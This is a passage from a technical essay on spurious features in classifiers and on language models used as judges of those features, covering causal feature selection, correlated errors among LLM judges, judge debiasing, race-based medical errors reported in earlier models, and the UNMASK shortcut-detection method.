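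Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the researchers either sorted some features wrongly or lacked data on other factors that affect both the features and the outcome. Nastl and Hardt dispute how often the theory's assumptions hold, not the theory itself. They add that even a real causal effect can depend on its setting. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. Both sides therefore agree that features identified as likely causes may not be stable.

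A simplified version of an experiment by Machlanski and colleagues shows when removing an unstable feature pays:

$$y = x + s\,r + \text{noise}$$

Let x and r be independent, and let x, r and the noise all have variance 1. The relation of x to y is stable, while s is the strength of r's relation to y. During training s is 1, so a regression on both features learns to predict x + r, and a regression on x alone learns to predict x. In new conditions, their expected squared errors are:

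$$E_{\text{both}} = 1 + (1-s)^2, \qquad E_{x} = 1 + s^2$$

| s in the new conditions | Error with both features | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1, unchanged | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5, half as strong | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −1, reversed | 5 | 2 |

The first error minus the second is 1 − 2s, so removing r reduces the error only when s is below one half. A feature that loses 40% of its strength is still worth keeping. The threshold is the same if x and r are correlated, as long as their correlation doesn't change.

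A judge will rarely know s, but can estimate how likely it is to change. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the relation stays the same and a 20% chance that it reverses. The average error is 1.8 with both features and 2 with x alone, so keeping r is better on average. Someone who could not accept an error of 5 if the relation reverses would still remove r. The theoretical argument for keeping only causal features concerns only the worst-case error.

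### Do ordinary datasets contain large enough shifts?

In the biographies, gender predicts the profession perfectly during training and not at all in the balanced test, so s falls from 1 to 0. Standard test datasets may contain much milder shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that on most of these datasets, the models most accurate in the training conditions are also the most accurate in the new ones. This would be unlikely if the models relied on shortcuts that had stopped working. The researchers conclude that many of these datasets can't show the benefit of removing shortcuts, because their shortcuts don't change in a way that does much harm.

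Averages may also hide the harm. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling many different kinds of examples can produce the same pattern, even when the pool contains subsets where models that do better in training conditions do worse in new ones. Nastl and Hardt's main results are averages over whole domains, so their tests could have missed such subsets.

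Results on medical data are similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts of varying strength to clinical datasets. Methods designed for new conditions clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was so strong that the ordinary classifier relied on it completely. That classifier then did worse than guessing when the researchers reversed the shortcut. Even in those cases, the methods designed for new conditions did much worse than a classifier trained without the artificial shortcut.

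### Using an uncertain feature less

Instead of removing a feature, we can give it less weight. In the example above, a predictor x + wr has an expected error of 1 + (s − w)². If s could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst-case error is 2 whether we keep r fully (w = 1) or remove it (w = 0). With w = 0.5, the worst-case error is 1.25.

Bühlmann describes anchor regression, a method that makes this kind of compromise when the training data come from several places. Let R be the predictor's error, Y − Xb, and let R_A be the part of that error that someone could predict from knowing which hospital a patient came from. The method solves:

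$$\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\left[(R - R_A)^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_A^2\right]$$

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ between hospitals. In a linear model, the solution minimizes the worst-case error over shifts whose squared size is up to γ times that of the shifts between the training hospitals. The method requires hospital labels but no shortcut labels. Someone still has to decide how large a shift to prepare for, and a judge with knowledge of the new hospital could help.

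*CAFE* (2026) provides some evidence for this softer use of causal knowledge. Its program uses an approximate map of causes and effects to build new features from existing ones, but doesn't strictly exclude any. The researchers tested it on Folktables, a set of prediction tasks based on US census surveys, with shifts from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. A classifier using CAFE's features kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. GRFG, a program that builds features from correlations, did worse than the raw features in two of the three shifts. These results don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who tested removing every feature that isn't a cause.

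### Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy

Even a correctly identified shortcut may be useful. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows how this can happen when the remaining features fully determine the outcome.

Suppose the outcome is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is q = z₁ + αz₂. The training data contain one example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so q = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of coefficients fit this example, and the usual training methods tend to find the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without the shortcut, the resulting predictor is 2z₁, so its coefficient for z₂ is 0 instead of 2. With the shortcut, the predictor is z₁ + q, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 2, the coefficient for z₂ is now exactly right. If α is −2, it is off by 4, compared with 2 without the shortcut.

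The training data can't show which of these is the case, because z₂ never varies in them. Khani and Liang prove that knowing the full relation between the shortcut and the outcome, in both training and test data, isn't enough to tell whether removing the shortcut will help, because the effect also depends on how the other features vary. Removing it can raise the error even when the shortcut and the outcome are independent in both sets, as in balanced data.

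They tested this on CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs, with 1,000 labeled examples. The task was to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut:

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings | Accuracy without earrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
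| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the shortcut raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points and lowered average accuracy by one point. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for. Accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings fell by nearly 11 points, a drop that can't be seen in either the average or the worst-group figure.

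Removing one shortcut can also increase a classifier's reliance on another. Suppose one intended feature and two shortcuts have the same value in every training example, and their coefficients must add up to 2. The smallest solution gives each a coefficient of 2/3. Removing one shortcut raises the other's coefficient to 1. In the photographs, removing hair colour as a second shortcut lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. A judge who finds only some of the shortcuts may therefore make the others more harmful.

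The accuracy lost by removing a shortcut shrinks with more data. In an experiment with pairs of digits, the gap between classifiers with and without the shortcut narrowed as Khani and Liang added training examples. Unlabeled data can help too. Khani and Liang used the lipstick classifier that had the earring feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second classifier, without that feature, on all the photographs. Its accuracy was 83.2% on average and 58.7% on the worst group, so it recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the improvement on the worst group.

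### How much is imperfect causal knowledge worth?

A judge may be able to narrow the possible sets of features to a list without knowing which set is right. Kostin and colleagues analyse how much such a list helps someone with plenty of data from the old setting and a few labeled examples from the new one. Their method trains a predictor on the old data for each set on the list. It uses the new examples to discard predictors that do clearly worse than one trained on the new examples alone. It then combines the remaining predictors and discards those whose predictions differ too much from the combination's.

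The number of new labels needed to choose between two predictors is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new setting. With fewer labels, no method can reliably do as well as the better predictor. In the skin cancer model, suppose one predictor uses all four features and the other leaves out the shifting symptom. At t = 3, their errors are 1.33 and 0.50, so Δ is 0.83. At t = 1.3, their errors are 0.52 and 0.50, so choosing between them takes about 40 times as many labels, but a wrong choice adds only 0.02 to the error. The method also requires a minimum number of labels that grows with the number of features, however large Δ is.

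The researchers simulated this model with four and eight labels from the new population. They compared a list based on full causal knowledge with a longer list and with all 16 possible sets of features. For small and large shifts, all three lists gave nearly the same error. They differed at medium shifts with four labels, where a longer list led to larger errors. In this example, causal knowledge was most useful when the shift was large enough to matter but too small to detect from a few labels.

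This also suggests a fix for methods such as LLM-Lasso, where cross-validation on patients from the old hospitals can restore a shortcut that the language model had correctly rejected. A few labeled patients from the new hospital could show that the shortcut no longer works. These patients would not have to form a balanced set, and nobody would have to label the shortcut.

### What to ask instead of "is it causal?"

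*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies cases where people change their features in response to a predictor. Suppose an insurer uses a car's colour and its safety features to predict claims. A driver who wants a lower premium can install more safety features, which makes a claim less likely, or choose another colour, which doesn't. The insurer should therefore not rely on colour, even if it predicted claims well in the past.

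The researchers prove that an insurer can do better than using only the causes of an outcome. It can also use effects of the outcome that nobody can disturb, either directly or through another effect, along with the other causes of those effects. They call the outcome's causes and these additions the *stable blanket*. For any particular change that doesn't act directly on the outcome, a predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as accurate as one based on the causes alone. In the skin cancer model, the stable blanket consists of the two causes and the steady symptom, and using it reduces the error from 1 to 0.5.

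Asking only whether someone can disturb a feature is still too strict. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is a fair coin flip and one of its effects, X₂, is open to any disturbance. Another effect, X₁, always matches the outcome when X₂ is 0 and is wrong with probability p when X₂ is 1. The stable blanket excludes X₁ because X₁ depends on X₂, so the predictor can only answer 50%, with an expected squared error of 0.25. But if p is 0.1, X₁ is right at least 90% of the time whatever happens to X₂, and using it lowers the error to 0.09 or less. A judge should therefore also consider how much a disturbance would weaken the feature's relation to the outcome.

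Better questions for a judge would be why the feature predicts the label in the training data, what could change that where people will use the classifier, and whether at least half of the relation's strength would remain. For some of the features discussed so far, the answers might be:

| Feature and label | Causal? | What could change the relation? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure; diabetes | No, an effect | Differences in how often doctors measure blood pressure | Probably |
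| Chest drain; collapsed lung | No, an effect of treatment | Using the classifier before treatment | No |
| Asthma; death from pneumonia | Yes | Doctors no longer sending these patients straight to intensive care | Not with the weight learned from the records |
| Car colour; insurance claim | No | Drivers choosing a colour to lower their premium | No |

Asthma is the clearest example of why the wording of the question matters. A judge asked to identify causes would keep asthma, because it does raise the risk of death. Asking why asthma predicts survival in the records would direct the judge's attention to the treatment these patients received.

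*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) lists three common sources of change for clinical models. The technology may differ, as when two hospitals' record systems define diagnoses differently. The patients may differ, as when doctors in the wider community use a model developed in hospitals. People's behaviour may also change, sometimes because the model leads to better treatment. A prompt could include a question about each of these. The review found only 18 papers on building clinical models to work in new populations, and it reports that the causal methods among them are rarely used.

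Even an expert's account of what can change may be incomplete. Kühne and colleagues tested their approach on a light tunnel, a physical device with coloured lamps and several light sensors. A causal map based on the device's documentation put only the lamp settings in the stable blanket. But the sensor readings were related in ways that the map ruled out, perhaps because of background light. A method that looked for relations that stayed the same across several training conditions did better than the predictor based on the map. This method needed no causal map, but it needed data from more than one condition.

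## What happens when the judge shares the shortcut?

The person who read the biography classifier's latents knew that men can be nurses and women can be professors, which the classifier's training data didn't show. A language model used as a judge may lack this advantage. It learned from text people wrote, and if that text links nursing with women as strongly as the classifier's training data does, the judge may keep the features it should remove.

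### Approving a shortcut or removing an intended feature

A judge can make two kinds of error: it can approve a shortcut, or it can remove an intended feature. Suppose a biography classifier has ten features, four about a person's work and six about gender. In the ambiguous training data all ten agree on every example, and training gives them equal weight, so each casts one vote for "nurse" or "professor". For a male nurse, the work features vote for "nurse" and the gender features for "professor":

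| What the judge does | Work features left | Gender features left | Lead of "nurse" over "professor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Removes all the gender features | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Approves two gender features | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Removes three work features as well as all the gender features | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Makes both errors | 1 | 2 | −1 |

With either error alone, the right answer still wins, but by a smaller margin. Real features are noisy, so a smaller margin means more mistakes. With both errors, the wrong answer wins again, even though the judge removed four of the six gender features.

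For a female nurse, every remaining feature supports the prediction "nurse" in all five rows, so a test on similar biographies can't be used to distinguish the rows. If the data includes a few counterexamples, removing a useful work feature may lower accuracy, but correctly removing a gender feature may lower it too. Cross-validation in LLM-Lasso has this problem.

### How medical texts came to carry a false association

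Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that the first widely used equation for this, published in 1999, also included the patient's race. The equation's developers justified this by claiming that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Later versions kept race, and for decades the equations overestimated the kidney function of Black patients.

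A classifier trained on hospital records from those years could learn the same adjustment. A language model trained on medical texts from those years could then approve race as a feature and give muscle mass as the reason. Both the records and the texts contain the error because doctors used the same equation.

Language models did repeat this claim. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude on nine questions, asking each question five times. All four models gave some false race-based answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race to calculate kidney function, even when the question didn't mention race, and some answers justified this with false statements about muscle mass. On lung capacity, the models mentioned race only when the question did.

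Doctors undertreat Black patients' pain compared with White patients' pain (Deb and Rodman, 2024, *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*). A classifier that learns from past prescriptions how much pain relief patients need could therefore use race as a shortcut. A judge that wrongly rates Black patients as less sensitive to pain would approve that shortcut. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 correctly answered all five times that there is no racial difference in pain threshold, while Claude sometimes answered that there is a biological one.

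Those models are long out of date, and later results are mixed. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* tested Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, two medical models from Google, on the same nine questions. Med-PaLM 2 answered the questions about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race without race-based errors, but some of the problems from the 2023 test remained. When human raters had a preference, health equity experts preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers, while physicians preferred the older model's.

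Other studies tested whether a patient's race changes a model's clinical decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 40 real cases, in which researchers varied the patient's stated race and sex. Neither affected the pain ratings or opioid recommendations of GPT-4 and Gemini. But all such tests of pain management stated the patient's race outright instead of suggesting it through a name. A model might show more bias when race is only implied.

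*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports 108 comparisons of diagnostic accuracy between racial groups, using three models that read text. There were no significant differences for GPT-5, three for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That total of four is no more than chance alone would produce, which is about five.

The association is clearer when models invent patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 short case descriptions covering 18 conditions. Compared with US statistics, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44%, and DeepSeek-R1 by 31%. Judging a feature by its name may be more like inventing a patient than diagnosing one, because the judge has no symptoms or test results to outweigh the association. If so, good results on real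 cases are weak evidence that a model will judge features well.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A judge can also share a shortcut because it resembles the model that labeled the classifier's training data. Developers often train one model on another's annotations. If the annotating model favors long answers, the classifier learns to favor them too, and a judge with the same preference will not flag length as a shortcut.

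In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. When nine models judged the answers of 39 others, each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

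Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

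Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. A difficult question may also have one especially tempting wrong option, which would lead models to make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause.

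Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine judges from seven model families add to one another. The judges labeled sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the natural language inference dataset, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent judges is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 examples. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

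In just over half of the errors that all nine judges made, they answered "contradiction", though only 16.5% of the examples were contradictions. Ordinary classifiers trained on this task learn to treat "never" and "nobody" as signs of contradiction. Kohli's results don't show whether the judges relied on such words, but a judge that did would probably approve them as features.

Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

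Older or smaller judges can add some independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the strongest models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies.

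None of these studies had models judge a classifier's features. They show that different models can make the same mistakes, but errors in judging shortcuts could be more or less correlated than the errors in these studies.

### Three judges with one blind spot

Suppose three judges review a classifier's features, and each misses 20% of the shortcuts. If their errors are independent, all three miss a given shortcut with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so removing every feature flagged by at least one judge would eliminate nearly all the shortcuts.

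Now suppose that 10% of the shortcuts are invisible to all three judges, perhaps because everything they read treats the association as true. Each judge still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one ninth of the visible shortcuts, which make up the other 90%. If those errors are independent, the share that all three miss is:

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

The three judges together now miss 10.1% of the shortcuts, more than twelve times as many as before. Adding seven more judges with the same blind spot would lower this only to 10.0%. The errors of any two judges in this example correlate at 0.44, which is within the range that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured.

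Removing whatever any judge flags also deletes more of the intended features. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 10% of them, independently of the others. Different rules for combining the judges then give these results:

| Remove a feature if flagged by | Shortcuts missed, independent errors | Shortcuts missed, 10% invisible | Intended features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge working alone | 20% | 20% | 10% |
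| Any of the three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two of the three | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 36.8% | 0.1% |

When judges share a blind spot, removing every feature that any judge flags discards almost ten times as many intended features as the majority rule, and reduces the share of missed shortcuts by three percentage points. The same rule would be much more attractive if the judges' errors were independent. Mu and Chen used the strictest rule on their clinical latents, requiring all three runs of one model to agree. This protects useful features but leaves many shortcuts in place.

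The best rule also depends on which error the judges tend to make. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that language models judging feedback on students' programs were too inclined to approve it. Letting a minority of the judges veto an approval reduced the problem. If judges are as inclined to approve features, one or two objections should probably count for more than they would in a simple majority vote.

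With only two judges, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that both accept the same false claim:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, so a more accurate pair can be better than a more varied one. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point. That rate fell with one method of measurement and rose with another.

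Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often the whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, including mathematics and programming, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help in those cases, because none of the answers is right.

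### Can someone estimate the judge's bias and subtract it?

If a judge favors long answers, it seems natural to estimate how much it favors them and correct its scores. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the judge's comparisons alone don't contain enough information to do this. They describe the chance that a judge prefers answer a to answer b as:

$$P(a \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

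The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's preference for length, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

Suppose a judge's choices imply that one long answer leads one short answer by 2 units. The long answer may be better by 2 units and the judge unbiased, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased by 2 units. Any split in between fits equally well. The same is true of a whole set of answers. Adding an amount δ to the quality of every long answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted choice unchanged:

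$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \delta x_i, \qquad c' = c - \delta$$

More comparisons don't help to estimate c. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of real verdicts, some with 26 times as many comparisons as others. In every set, changing c and adjusting the qualities to match fitted the data exactly as well as before. Only the preference for position can be estimated, because the same two answers can appear in either order.

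Statistical software will return an estimate of c, but only by adding the assumption that quality and length are unrelated. The correction helps when that is roughly true. In one test, researchers wrote answers whose length was unrelated to their quality, and each judge had to find the best five of 30. With the correction, five inexpensive judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. It made no difference for most of the stronger judges, which already found all five.

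On other data, length was related to the reference scores, and the correction made the results worse:

| Data | Source of the reference scores | Best answers found, before | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, summaries of articles | People | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar, answers to prompts | GPT-4 | 58% | 52% |

On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, perhaps because they covered more of the article. The correction treated this real difference in quality as bias and removed part of it. Nectar is harder to interpret because its reference scores come from GPT-4, which also gives detailed answers higher scores. The lower score on Nectar could mean that the correction removed real quality there too, or that it removed a bias GPT-4 shares with the judge.

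The same problem arises when a language model judges features. If it gives "she" a high score as a sign of nursing, the score could reflect a real connection or the judge's association between nursing and women. Asking the judge to score more features won't show which explanation is right. Lin and colleagues found a similar limit for classifiers, whose training data alone can't establish which feature is reliable.

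Xu and colleagues offer two ways around the limit, both of which add information. In the first, a program shows the judge a short and a long version of the same content. The versions have the same quality by design, so any preference that remains after correcting for their order reveals c. Similarly, a judge of latents could score the same passages before and after "she" is changed to "he". But someone has to think of gender to make this change, so the method can't find a bias that nobody suspects.

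The second way is to apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the original scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But it applied helpful corrections only 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40.

### Does it help to tell the judge about its bias?

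Many cues besides length influence judges. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges on 12 cues, including fake citations, confident wording and claims that most people prefer one answer. They added a cue to pairs of answers without changing which answer was better, then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. This share ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically as a judge.

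These figures overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts change in the other direction. Adding the cues made 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong, but also corrected 291 wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

The race and gender tests added a statement such as "I am black" to the start of the better answer. In the race test, this reversed between 12.7% and 55.0% of the correct verdicts. Some judges may have marked the answer down for opening with an irrelevant statement, whatever it said. Comparing "I am black" with "I am white" would isolate the effect of race.

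A similar study, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that unfavorable cues matter more than favorable ones. Adding irrelevant negative cues to answers, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked them, lowered the average score on a ten-point scale by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, with five other judges in between. The researchers also found directions in three judges' activations that corresponded to particular biases. Subtracting such a direction brought biased scores back close to normal, so methods for removing a shortcut from a classifier can also work on a judge. But finding the direction required pairs of answers that differed only in a cue the researchers had chosen.

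Simply warning a judge is much easier. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared two ways of doing this with three models. In one, the prompt described the bias before the model judged the answers. In the other, the model made its choice, looked for signs of the bias in it and then decided again. The table gives Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy, or for position, how often its choice stayed the same when the answers changed places:

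| Irrelevant cue | No warning | Warning beforehand | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Position | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |

The warning helped most with fake citations and made results slightly worse for position and formatting. Reviewing afterwards improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias.

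Naming the right bias in the prompt matters. When the researchers asked Claude only to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on fake citations rose from 78.8% to 80.8%, about a third of the gain from a review that named the bias. On length, the general prompt produced less than a fifth of the gain from naming the bias, but on position and emotional tone it worked just as well. An engineer who doesn't know which shortcut the judge shares can therefore expect some improvement from a general warning, but perhaps not on the shortcuts that most need correcting.

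Training can also reduce known biases. Zhou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter judge on examples in which wrong answers contained the misleading cues. Before training, the cues could reverse 26.9% of the judge's correct verdicts; afterward, they could reverse 10.8%. The same training without those examples lowered the figure to 20.7%. These examples are counterexamples for the judge, so this repair again relies on special data, but developers could collect the data once and use the judge on many classifiers.

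### Can a judge know better than it predicts?

A shared shortcut may well matter less than these results suggest, because the judge only has to assess whether a feature should count, not make the classifier's predictions. It may assess this correctly even if the same feature sways its own predictions. Similarly, a doctor who unknowingly underestimates Black patients' pain may still say, sincerely and correctly, that race is no reason to give less pain relief.

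Language models sometimes state the right principle and fail to apply it. In the study by Omiye and colleagues, almost all the models explained correctly that race is a social construct but also gave race-based formulas. Similarly, in the review experiment, Claude often recognised that a citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its choice had been unbiased. Warning it beforehand corrected 62 of its 106 mistakes on fake citations, so in many cases it could judge properly once the prompt drew attention to the problem.

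Models' reports about themselves are also a poor guide to their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a gap between the two in tests of model personality. This partly supports the argument, because it suggests that what a model says can differ from what it does. But it also means that a judge's correct statement about a feature doesn't show that the feature has no influence on the judge's own work. This matters if the same model also writes training examples, as in Crome, or edits inputs, as in CTTA.

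*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found small effects of this kind on predictions. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same dental X-rays with different descriptions of the patient. It recommended very slightly more invasive treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for White ones. A model like this might well reject race as a feature for reading dental X-rays. Researchers could test the argument directly by asking each model both to make the predictions and to judge the features, then checking whether the models most swayed by race are also the most likely to approve it as a feature.

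The argument is much weaker when the judge holds a false belief about the subject. A model that rates gender as irrelevant to nursing but is still swayed by "she" has the information needed to reject the shortcut. That information is missing in a model that accepts the claim about muscle mass, so it will list race as a medically relevant feature and explain why. Asking it to reason carefully may only produce a better explanation of the error. The wording of the question also mattered for the models of 2023, which did well when asked about the genetic basis of race and badly when asked to calculate a Black patient's lung capacity. A prompt about the predictors of lung disease may be closer to the second question.

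A judge also has to recognise a feature before it can judge its relevance. If a latent responds to "she" but the passages that activate it most strongly happen to be about nurses, a judge that associates nursing with women may label it a nursing latent and keep it. The judge could make this mistake even if it correctly states that gender has nothing to do with the profession.

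## How can a judgment be checked without a balanced dataset?

A judge can misread a feature or share the classifier's false association, so its decisions need an independent check. A balanced dataset would provide the best test, but anyone who had one could use it to repair the classifier directly. Other tests don't require balanced data, but each checks only part of the judgment.

### Testing whether the classifier uses a feature

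Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a program that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers and tests whether the classifier relies on them:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur in the examples but that the task doesn't require, and writes each pattern as a line of code. One rule is true whenever the second sentence of a pair contains "never", "no" or another negation.
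2. A program runs the rules on 5,000 examples and keeps those that predict a label in one part of the data and again in the rest. It then looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is different, and drops the rule unless the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.
3. GPT-4o makes counterfactual edits that remove the pattern but should leave the correct label unchanged. The program runs the rule again to confirm that the pattern is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label of the edited text without being told what it should be.
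4. The rules then serve as group labels. The program sorts the training data by class and by whether each confirmed pattern is present, takes equal numbers from each group, and retrains the classifier.

The third step measures how much each edit changes the classifier's predicted probability p of the label y that goes with the pattern:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

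The program counts a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, ten of which reached the editing step. The table shows four of them, tested on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

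| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always" or similar in the first, "never" or similar in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

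Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so two classifiers trained on the same data can use different shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a classifier may ignore a strong correlation, but they had only 27 edited examples for that pattern. BERT's average change was about as large as for ordinary negation, and they estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

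One test of the repair was HANS, a dataset designed to catch classifiers that rely on shared words. The best of several retraining methods raised BERT's accuracy there from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Retraining only the last layer did not help on this task, but it worked best on CivilComments, where the classifier has to recognise toxic online comments. The usual shortcut in that dataset is the mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people. UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight groups that people had annotated, without using the annotations. Retraining on UNMASK's groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used the annotations.

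### An edit can't show that a feature is illegitimate

Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect on CivilComments. It lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, compared with 43 to 52 points for the patterns about identity. UNMASK lists the insults as a shortcut too, but calling someone an idiot is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The edits show that the classifier uses both kinds of pattern, but can't show which kind it should use.

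Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps, without a classifier, on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. In the safety questions, the strongest pattern was refusing a request involving personal information. In the data held back for checking, people always preferred the answers with this pattern. Such a refusal may well be the right answer, in which case a reward model should learn to prefer it.

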